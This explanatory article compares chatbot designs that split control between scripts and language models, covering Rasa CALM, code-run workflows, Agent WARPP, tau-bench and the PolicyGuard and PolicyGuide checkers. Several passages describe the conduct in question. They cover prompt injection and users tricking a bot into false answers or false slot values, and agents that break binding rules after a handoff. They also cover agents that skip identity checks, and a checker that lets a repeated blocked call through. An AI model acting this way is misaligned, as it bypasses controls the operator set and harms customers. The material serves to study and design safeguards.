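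The design of Air Canada's chatbot is unknown because, according to the tribunal, the airline provided no information about the chatbot's nature. A language model may have invented the policy, or a person may have written the misleading sentence years earlier. An airline employee admitted that the words were misleading and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, which fits either explanation. Commentators often treat the case as one of a language model inventing a policy. The title of Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, for instance, says that the chatbot "fabricated" it.

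Despite the uncertainty, the ruling is just as relevant to a bank with dialog rails, because the tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. A scripted answer that an employee approved before the fees changed could lead to the same result as one a model made up. Scripts make outdated answers easier to find and correct, but someone still has to do that work.

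The ruling has limited legal force. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, it doesn't bind courts in the United States, and the tribunal reached it by applying ordinary principles about careless statements. Lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) likewise treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

According to the Mondaq analysis, a bot can also get a bank into trouble by treating a legally important message as ordinary conversation, even if it says nothing false. Under US Regulation E, a bank that receives a valid notice of an error in an electronic transfer, whether oral or written, must start a set procedure. Whether "That transfer was not mine" in a chat window counts as notice depends on what else the customer wrote and on the bank's own procedures. If the fallback politely refuses, the complaint could stay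 in a log that nobody in the disputes department reads. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed failures to recognize disputes among the recurring risks of bank chatbots, along with poor access to human staff. A dialog rail that always opens a case for a disputed payment would be worth writing even if few customers used it.

The Australian tour operator Journey Beyond deliberately moved toward a closed fallback, according to iTnews' *Journey Beyond finds safer path to customer AI with agentic agents* (2026). The company says it could not keep conversational chatbots to their intended purpose. Its head of technology, Madhumita Mazumdar, tested one for a safari park by asking whether she would see a tiger, and it correctly said no. When she then asked whether she would see one if a zebra were equal to a tiger, it said yes.

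Journey Beyond now has four customer-facing agents on Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce. They work within defined tasks and approved sources. If an agent can't answer a question, it opens a case and an employee contacts the customer later. The rail agent checks the customer's identity before it shares booking details, and sends a link when the customer is ready to book.

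The design of the new system is known in outline, but the article doesn't describe how the earlier chatbot worked or what instructions it had. All the evidence comes from the company. Mazumdar reports that Agentforce, given the same question and the same data, replied that a zebra is not a tiger. That is only one question, and a newer model with no script might have answered it correctly too. The company doesn't say how many customers now have to wait for an employee to call.

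## Other ways to divide control between a script and a language model

In NeMo Guardrails, a written flow decides the chatbot's next step if one fits, and otherwise the language model proposes a step. Other developers divide the work differently. The main question for each design is what decides the next step of a procedure:

| Design | What the model does | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
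| Commands | Translates the conversation into instructions for a flow engine | The flow engine |
| Workflow in code | Answers set questions when the program calls it | An ordinary program |
| Procedure in the prompt | Reads the written procedure and runs the conversation | The model |
| Supervised agent | Runs the conversation | The model, though a second component can block or redirect it |

### Commands for a flow engine

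Rasa's CALM, which Bocklisch and colleagues presented in 2024 as the successor to their intent-based bots, is the system most similar to dialog rails. Both have a flow engine that runs written flows. NeMo Guardrails reduces each message to one canonical form, whereas the model in CALM writes a list of commands, usually one to three.

A CALM flow lists what the bot has to find out and do, and has no lines for the customer's messages. The lost-card procedure could look like this:

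```
block_lost_card:
  description: block a card that the customer has lost
  steps:
    - collect: card
    - collect: confirm_block
      ask_before_filling: true
      next:
        - if: not slots.confirm_block
          then:
            - action: utter_nothing_blocked
              next: "END"
        - else: verify
    - id: verify
      action: check_identity
      next:
        - if: slots.verified
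          then:
            - action: block_card
            - action: utter_block_result
              next: "END"
        - else:
            - action: utter_refuse_unverified
              next: "END"
```

At a `collect` step, the bot asks the customer for a value and stores it in a slot, a named variable. The bot skips the question if the customer has already given the value, unless the developer has set `ask_before_filling`. Actions whose names begin with `utter_` send a prewritten reply.

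The model has seven commands. It can start or cancel a flow, set a slot, ask the customer to choose between flows, hand over to a person, answer from a collection of documents, or make small talk. To choose among them it receives the conversation so far, the flow definitions and the slots that the current flow still needs. These examples are invented, and the last assumes that the bank also has flows for freezing and cancelling cards:

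| Customer's message | Commands |
|---|---|
| "I've lost my debit card, and how much is in my account?" | `StartFlow(block_lost_card)`, `SetSlot(card, debit)`, `StartFlow(ask_balance)` |
| "Sorry, I meant my credit card" | `SetSlot(card, credit)` |
| "I want to stop my card" | `Clarify(freeze_card, cancel_card)` |

A single intent could record only one of the two requests in the first message. CALM has no command for corrections, because setting a slot again replaces the old value. The model can also use the bot's question to interpret an indirect answer. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a bot asks whether the customer is travelling in economy, the customer answers "sadly", and the model sets the slot to true.

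The engine keeps the active flows in a stack and works on the top one. If the customer answers "Which card have you lost?" with "What's my balance?", the balance flow goes on top. When it ends, the engine removes it and returns to the lost-card flow, where the customer still has to say which card is lost. Ready-made flows called repair patterns handle such interruptions, as well as corrections and cancellations, so the developer only has to write the normal steps of each task. The Colang version of the bank bot did not repeat the question about the card after the interruption.

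The `confirm_block` step lets the customer correct the card before the bot blocks it. Bocklisch and colleagues use a similar step in a money transfer. When the customer changes $100 to $110 at that point, the bot updates the amount and asks for confirmation again.

The commands can fill slots and add flows to the stack, but they can't directly remove or rewrite a flow that is already there. According to Bocklisch and colleagues, this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic through prompt injection. The claim is reasonable for the order of the steps, but a user might still trick the model into filling a slot with a false value, so the bank should let only the identity check set `verified`. The model can also start the wrong flow by mistake, as it might for the customer whose card was declined in Spain.

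Bocklisch and colleagues built two versions of a bank assistant that could transfer money, order replacement cards and do several other tasks. One used CALM with GPT-4 and the other used Rasa's older intent-based design. They ran 71 test conversations of 2 to 19 turns on each version. CALM passed 68 and the intent-based version passed 34. In the largest group of tests, CALM passed all 24 conversations and the intent-based version passed 22. Almost all of the difference came from the other 47 conversations, of which CALM passed 44 and the intent-based version passed 12. The CALM version was also shorter, with 1,169 lines of code and data compared with 1,713.

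The researchers used these same tests to guide their work on both versions, and they warn against relying heavily on the numbers. The tests covered different conversation paths but not different ways of phrasing the same message. The comparison also provides little evidence about CALM's advantage over dialog rails or over a model that runs the conversation by itself, since CALM was compared only with an intent-based bot.

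When a bot has too many flows to fit in a prompt, CALM uses a search step like the one in NeMo Guardrails and gives the model only the flows whose descriptions are most similar to the latest message. In the researchers' experiments, the right flow was always included when the prompt had 20 flows. By comparison, the default prompt in NeMo Guardrails has only five sample messages.

### An ordinary program that calls the model

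A developer can also write the procedure in a general-purpose language such as Python and call the model only where the program needs to interpret or produce text. For a lost card, this could look as follows:

```
def lost_card(chat):
    card = None
    while card is None:
        answer = chat.ask("Which card have you lost?")
        card = model.pick(answer, chat.cards)
    if not check_identity(chat):
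        return chat.send("I couldn't verify your identity.")
    if block_card(card):
        chat.send("I've blocked your card.")
    else:
        chat.send("I couldn't block it. Please call us.")
```

The program uses the model only for `model.pick`, which returns one of the customer's cards or nothing. The model's answer cannot make the program skip the identity check.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general argument for this design in *LLM-as-Code*. They assign looping, branching and stopping to code, because these have exactly one correct execution and programming languages already guarantee it. They use a model for work with no single correct answer, such as summarizing a text or judging an unclear sentence. Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarizes each and writes a report. A model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth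 or stop early, whereas a three-line `for` loop always runs eight times. A stronger model makes such mistakes less often, but they argue that it can never rule them out, because it draws every decision from a probability distribution.

This matters most in long procedures, because errors add up from step to step. For the lost-card flow, the argument is therefore less about the average result than about the rare case in which the bot skips the identity check. Qi and colleagues also deliberately leave a gap in the guarantee. Their programs can let the model choose the next stage, but only from the stages the program allows.

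One of their tests was OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Their system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks within 15 steps. The public leaderboard listed 72.1% for the same model and 80.4% for the best system in their comparison, both with up to 100 steps. The researchers copied these scores instead of running the other systems themselves. The systems may also differ in more than what controls the loop, so the 15-point gain with the same model can't be attributed to the design alone.

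*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Alibaba and tests it more thoroughly. An expert's procedure is turned into a program, called a blueprint, and an engine runs it and checks the model's output before using it. The main test was TravelPlanner, in which a system receives a request, such as a week's trip within a budget, and must produce a complete itinerary that meets the request and follows common-sense rules, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice.

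With each system using Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint system produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system in which several model-based agents work together, and 10.40% for ReAct, in which one model chooses every step. The blueprint helps prevent repeated restaurants, for example, because the program keeps a list of those already in the plan and removes them from the options it gives the model. The blueprint system had no repeats, while ATLAS had 20 and ReAct had 156, even though both were prompted to avoid them.

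The published figures are inconsistent, however. Qiu and colleagues describe a test on 1,000 requests, averaged over three runs, but their system's scores of 35.56%, 54.44% and 38.89% can't come from three runs of 1,000. All three match whole numbers out of 180, the size of the benchmark's separate validation set (35.56% is 64 out of 180). The 18.00% for ATLAS can't come from 180 requests, so the headline comparison may be between two different sets of tasks. The researchers also count only 11 breaches of common-sense rules by their system, even though about 46% of its plans broke at least one.

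The blueprint's knowledge about good itineraries could have given it an unfair advantage, so Qiu and colleagues put all of its rules into the other systems' prompts and compared the systems on 100 requests. Their system scored 37.2, and ATLAS, the best of the others, scored 24.5. They conclude that a rule works better in code than in a prompt. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. By the scoring method they describe, the main results would give about 71 and 64, and they don't explain why the scores here are so much lower.

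Code enforces only the rules a programmer has included. The blueprint system's checks focused on the common-sense rules, so it broke 336 of the requirements users stated in their requests, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues say more checks would close this gap.

Two other programs diagnose software failures. One has to copy the memory of a faulty server, which briefly slows the server down, so the program blocks the copy while customers are still using the server. Before the company added this check, engineers copied memory from servers in use about six times a quarter. Afterwards, they never did. These before-and-after figures come from the company's own operations. The check uses the same mechanism as an identity check inside `block_card`.

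None of these tests includes a customer who changes the subject. In the Python sketch, if a customer responds to the question about the card with "What's my balance?", the program repeats its question until they name a card. CALM has built-in handling for such detours, but here the programmer has to write it. Qiu and colleagues recommend their approach for well-defined procedures and general agents for open-ended problems. Qi and colleagues make a similar exception for exploratory work.

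### The procedure in the prompt

The simplest design gives the model the procedure as text and a set of tools (actions it can call), then lets it run the conversation. The bank can change a rule by editing a sentence, and the model can handle detours when they arise. But at every turn, the model has to work out again which step of the procedure it is on.

*Agent WARPP* (Mazzolenis and Zhang, 2025) tried to make this easier by shortening the text. The system, developed at the investment company Vanguard, divides the work among several agents. One identifies the customer's request. While a second verifies the customer, a third looks up the customer's data and removes every branch of the procedure that can't apply. For a customer with only one card, for instance, it could remove the instructions for choosing a card. A final agent then completes the task using the shortened text and only the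 tools mentioned in it.

The researchers tested five tasks from banking, air travel and a hospital, with 50 invented customers for each. GPT-4o played the customers. They compared the full system with the same agents using the complete procedure, and with a single ReAct agent. The table shows how often the system made exactly the expected sequence of agent handovers and tool calls, averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

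| Task | ReAct | Several agents, full text | Several agents, shortened text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update an address | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Withdraw retirement funds | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| Book a flight | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Cancel a flight | 59% | 94% | 86% |
| Pay a hospital bill | 16% | 16% | 56% |

For the four shorter tasks, most of the improvement came from dividing the work, and shortening the text added little. Shortening it worsened results on the flight cancellation task, mainly because Llama 3 sometimes described a tool call instead of making it. The shorter text made a large difference only on the hospital bill task, which had more than 15 tools and many branches.

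Exact sequence is a strict measure, since one extra or misplaced call fails the whole conversation. On the hospital task, the full system had an F1 score of 95 out of 100 for choosing the right tools, but 44% of its conversations departed from the expected sequence. A misplaced but harmless lookup, which the customer won't notice, fails a conversation just as a missing identity check does.

The models in this study date from 2024. Evidence about newer models usually comes from tau-bench, a test launched in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task gives a simulated customer an identity and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for searching and changing a database. A later version, tau2-bench, adds telephone support tasks, in which the customer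 must do some of the steps on their own phone.

Because a company needs its bot to work every time, researchers usually run each task several times and report Pass^k. If c of n runs succeed, the task scores C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k runs picked at random from the n all succeeded. With four runs per task, Pass^1 is the average success rate, and Pass^4 is the share of tasks that succeeded all four times. A task that succeeds in three of four runs counts as 0.75 in the first average and 0 in the second.

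Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, ran GPT 5.4 on tau2-bench with nothing but the policy in its prompt. The last column is a calculation of what Pass^4 would be if every run had the same, independent chance of success:

| Subject | Tasks | Pass^1 | Pass^4 | Pass^4 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 46.0% | 16.8% |
| Retail | 114 | 80.0% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Telecom | 114 | 38.4% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

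The agent completed four retail tasks in five, but only three in five reliably. The actual Pass^4 is much higher than the figure in the last column, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A bank could use a similar test to find which requests it can safely leave to the model.

Other published scores are much higher. On the *Tau2 Telecom* page of LLM Stats, a website that collects results, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 99.3%. The models' developers reported all 30 scores there, and nobody has verified them. The scores average 78.6%, about twice GPT 5.4's score in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, so the difference probably depends heavily on the test settings as well as the model.

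Scores have risen quickly. In Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for the original airline tasks, the best result with models from 2025 was 56%. By 2026, according to Sierra, leading models routinely exceeded 80% on the first try in all three subjects. Sierra then released a harder test, tau-Knowledge, which spreads the rules over a large collection of documents. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and 9.3% in all four runs. Even when given the right documents, models scored at most about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Sierra says results have since improved.

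### Rules that weaken in a handoff

When several agents share a task, as in Agent WARPP, each may work from text that another agent wrote. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found that a binding rule can become a mere remark when one agent passes it to another. In their example, a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before it is sent out. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the document.

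The researchers ran 1,296 simulated office tasks in which the reviewing agent had correctly identified the obstacle. When the software passed on the finding unchanged, no later agent broke the rule. When the note left the obstacle for its owner to deal with, the rule was no longer binding in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. After repeated summarizing, the rule was no longer binding in 97.2% of cases, although only 31.9% ended in a forbidden action.

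The researchers then repaired some of the damaged notes. In 128 runs with the unrepaired notes, the second agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. After the researchers restored the full rule (the order to stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime), the rate fell to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorization reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the notes just as misleading for the next reader.

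The second agent's instructions explain part of the effect. It was told to treat the note as authoritative and not to count a remark as an obstacle unless it explicitly ordered a stop. It also couldn't look up the original policy. An agent that could might have done better, and the tasks were artificial, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in a company.

For the bank, this is a reason to store the result of an identity check as a variable rather than in prose. In a flow or a program, `verified` remains either true or false however many components pass it on. A single summary can turn "The customer must pass an identity check before any block" into "identity checks are standard for card requests", which drops the requirement. Qi and colleagues' design replaces each finished call with a one-line summary in the model's prompts, so it could have the same problem there, but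 conditions written into the program would remain.

### An agent under supervision

In a fourth arrangement, the model still runs the conversation, but a second component monitors it. Simple versions check only the tool call. They can reject a card number of the wrong length, but they can't detect whether the customer agreed to blocking the card, because the call is the same either way. Of the 43 requirements in tau-bench's airline policy, 29 depend on the dialogue or on the results of earlier calls.

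*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, June 2026) uses a second language model as the checker. It runs whenever the agent proposes a tool call that would change something, such as a booking or a refund. The checker reads the conversation, the policy and a list of requirements for that tool, which another model has extracted from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also sends the agent a message about what is missing. In the lost card example, the message might be "Ask the customer to confirm that you should block the debit card ending in 12."

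Kang and colleagues compare their design with NeMo Guardrails, among others. They grant that the toolkit works at the level of the dialogue, but object that it is "bound to scripted Colang flows" and so can't reason about a policy that nobody has turned into flows. The objection is fair for requests the developer didn't foresee. For the lost card, though, the bank wants a fixed script, and the flexible checker can also make mistakes. Kang and colleagues didn't run NeMo Guardrails in their experiments, so their criticism rests on a comparison of features.

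They tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and checker. In 24 of the tasks the agent should refuse the forbidden part of a request, and in 26 it should make a change after following the proper steps. These are the shares of tasks that succeeded in all four runs:

| Model | All tasks, unchecked | All tasks, checked | Refusals, unchecked | Refusals, checked | Changes, unchecked | Changes, checked |
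|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 75% | 100% | 23% | 23% |

The checker made refusals reliable but did little to help the agents complete legitimate requests. The results for individual models are uncertain because there were so few tasks, and only the combined results clearly exceed chance. In retail and telecom, GPT 5.4 gained less than one point.

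Further tests support the claim that the dialogue matters. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of the checker, all 104 attempts at a legitimate change failed because the checker had no evidence that the customer had agreed. When the agent reviewed its own calls instead of relying on the checker, its overall score rose by 4 points rather than 12. ToolGuard, an older system that checks only the call, lowered Claude's score from 72% to 58% by blocking too many legitimate changes.

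PolicyGuard checks only tool calls that change something, so it misses an agent that promises a refund without calling a tool, or one that skips an early step and never proposes a change. In August 2026, the same researchers presented PolicyGuide, which supervises the whole procedure. Before the service goes live, a model converts the policy into a graph of steps and branches. The researchers checked the graphs by hand but did not edit them. After each customer message, the checker finds the first incomplete step in the graph and tells the agent to do it next. Ordinary code stores each open request's position in the graph, so an interruption doesn't erase it.

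With GPT 5.4, the average Pass^4 over the three subjects rose from 42% to 62%. The gains differed widely:

| Subject | Policy in the prompt only | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Requirements about the order of steps probably explain the pattern. Kang and colleagues report that 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy prescribe an order, such as diagnosing a fault before suggesting a repair, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

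To find out which part of PolicyGuide made the difference, the researchers removed parts of it and ran 40 telecom tasks:

| Version | Pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 25.0% |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt as well | 32.5% |
| Checker with the policy but no graph | 35.0% |
| FlowAgent with the same procedure | 35.0% |
| Checker with the graph (PolicyGuide) | 67.5% |

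Giving the agent a better description of the procedure, by adding the graph to its prompt, didn't help much. It made no difference on telecom tasks that required a change, and in retail it lowered the overall score from 57.5% to 35%. The large gain came only when a separate component tracked the agent's position in the graph. FlowAgent, the supervised system by Shi and colleagues, also controls the order of steps, but here it worked from an automatic translation of PolicyGuide's graph, so a procedure written for it by hand might have produced a better result.

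PolicyGuide advises the agent but can't guarantee that it complies. If the agent proposes a call that would make a change the current step doesn't allow, the software removes the call once and explains what is missing. It then stops blocking such calls until the customer's next message, so if the agent ignores the advice and repeats the call, the call goes through. If the checker fails, the conversation continues without it. A bank using a system like this would still need its own gate in `block_card`. The checker costs about $0.40 per conversation.

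### Do better models make scripts unnecessary?

PolicyGuide complicates the researchers' earlier criticism of NeMo Guardrails. In June they faulted that system for depending on scripted flows, but by August their own best system followed a graph of prescribed steps. The graph differs from a scripted flow because a model produces it, the agent chooses its own words, and the checker can accept a step completed in an unexpected way. It is still a script in the relevant sense, because the order of the steps is fixed before the conversation begins.

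People who expect scripts to disappear can point to the pace of improvement on tau-bench and to signs that strong models gain less from added controls. In the Agent WARPP study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the exact expected sequence for booking flights every time, even as a single ReAct agent, while Llama 3 rose from 12% to 92% with the full system. PolicyGuard added 16 points for a small version of GPT 5.4, 12 for the full version and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest of the three without it. In the travel test, changing the model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised ATLAS from 18% to 35%, close to the blueprint system's 40% with Gemini. If this continues, a bank that spends months writing flows could find that the next model can follow most of them from a page of instructions and respond better to customers who leave the script.

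The opposing case, that structure still helps, is strongest for long procedures. On the hospital bill task, shortening the text and dividing the work helped the strongest model most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 18% to 76%, and Llama 3 from 14% to 36%. Structure may therefore stay useful as models improve, but for harder tasks than before.

Outcome scores can also hide skipped steps. Two of PolicyGuide's developers independently listed, in order, the steps each of the 40 telecom tasks required, and then compared their lists. They counted a conversation as valid only if it reached the right outcome and included every required step in order. Of the unsupervised agent's 160 conversations, 17.5% were valid, compared with 13.1% of PolicyGuard's and 56.2% of PolicyGuide's. Among the conversations that reached the right outcome, only 35% of the unsupervised agent's and 63% of PolicyGuide's followed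 the whole procedure. Skipped steps can matter even when the outcome is right, for example when a bank has to prove it checked a customer's identity.

A low error rate is different from a rule that can't fail. Suppose a model alone handles 10,000 lost-card conversations and gets 99.3% of them right. The other 70 could include cards blocked without an identity check. A scripted bot that recognizes each message with 95% accuracy would fail to complete about 975 of the same two-message conversations. But with a gate inside `block_card`, none of its failures would be an unverified block. The model alone is much better for customers on average, but the scripted bot is better at preventing unverified blocks. The bank could also put the gate behind the model and drop the rest of the script, so the need for a hard rule on one action doesn't by itself justify scripting the whole conversation.

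The published results can't settle the dispute, because each study compares its system with something different. CALM was compared with an intent-based bot, the blueprint system was compared with systems that planned trips, and Qi and colleagues compared a computer-operating agent with scores from a leaderboard. None of these studies ran NeMo Guardrails. Even the two studies by Kang and colleagues divide the same 114 telecom tasks differently. The PolicyGuard study has 88 refusals and 26 changes, while the PolicyGuide study has 43 and 71, so only the overall scores are comparable.

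PolicyGuide also uses more computing than the unsupervised agent, because it calls a second model after every customer message. The unsupervised agent got no equivalent allowance for checking its own work in that experiment, so some of the gain could come from the extra computing. Results from the version with a checker but no graph suggest that this accounts for only part of the gain.

Sierra's latest release of the test, tau3-Bench, also corrects older tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections aren't strictly comparable. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* cites an audit in which small ambiguities in a policy rule or in the expected database entry changed whether a conversation counted as a success. Such details could account for a gap of two or three points between a scripted and an unscripted system.

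In both Agent WARPP and tau2-bench, a language model plays the customer. This simulated customer has a goal, answers questions and usually stays until the end, whereas real customers send short replies such as "the blue one", forget what the bot asked and close the app. None of these studies measures whether a script or a model without one serves real customers better.
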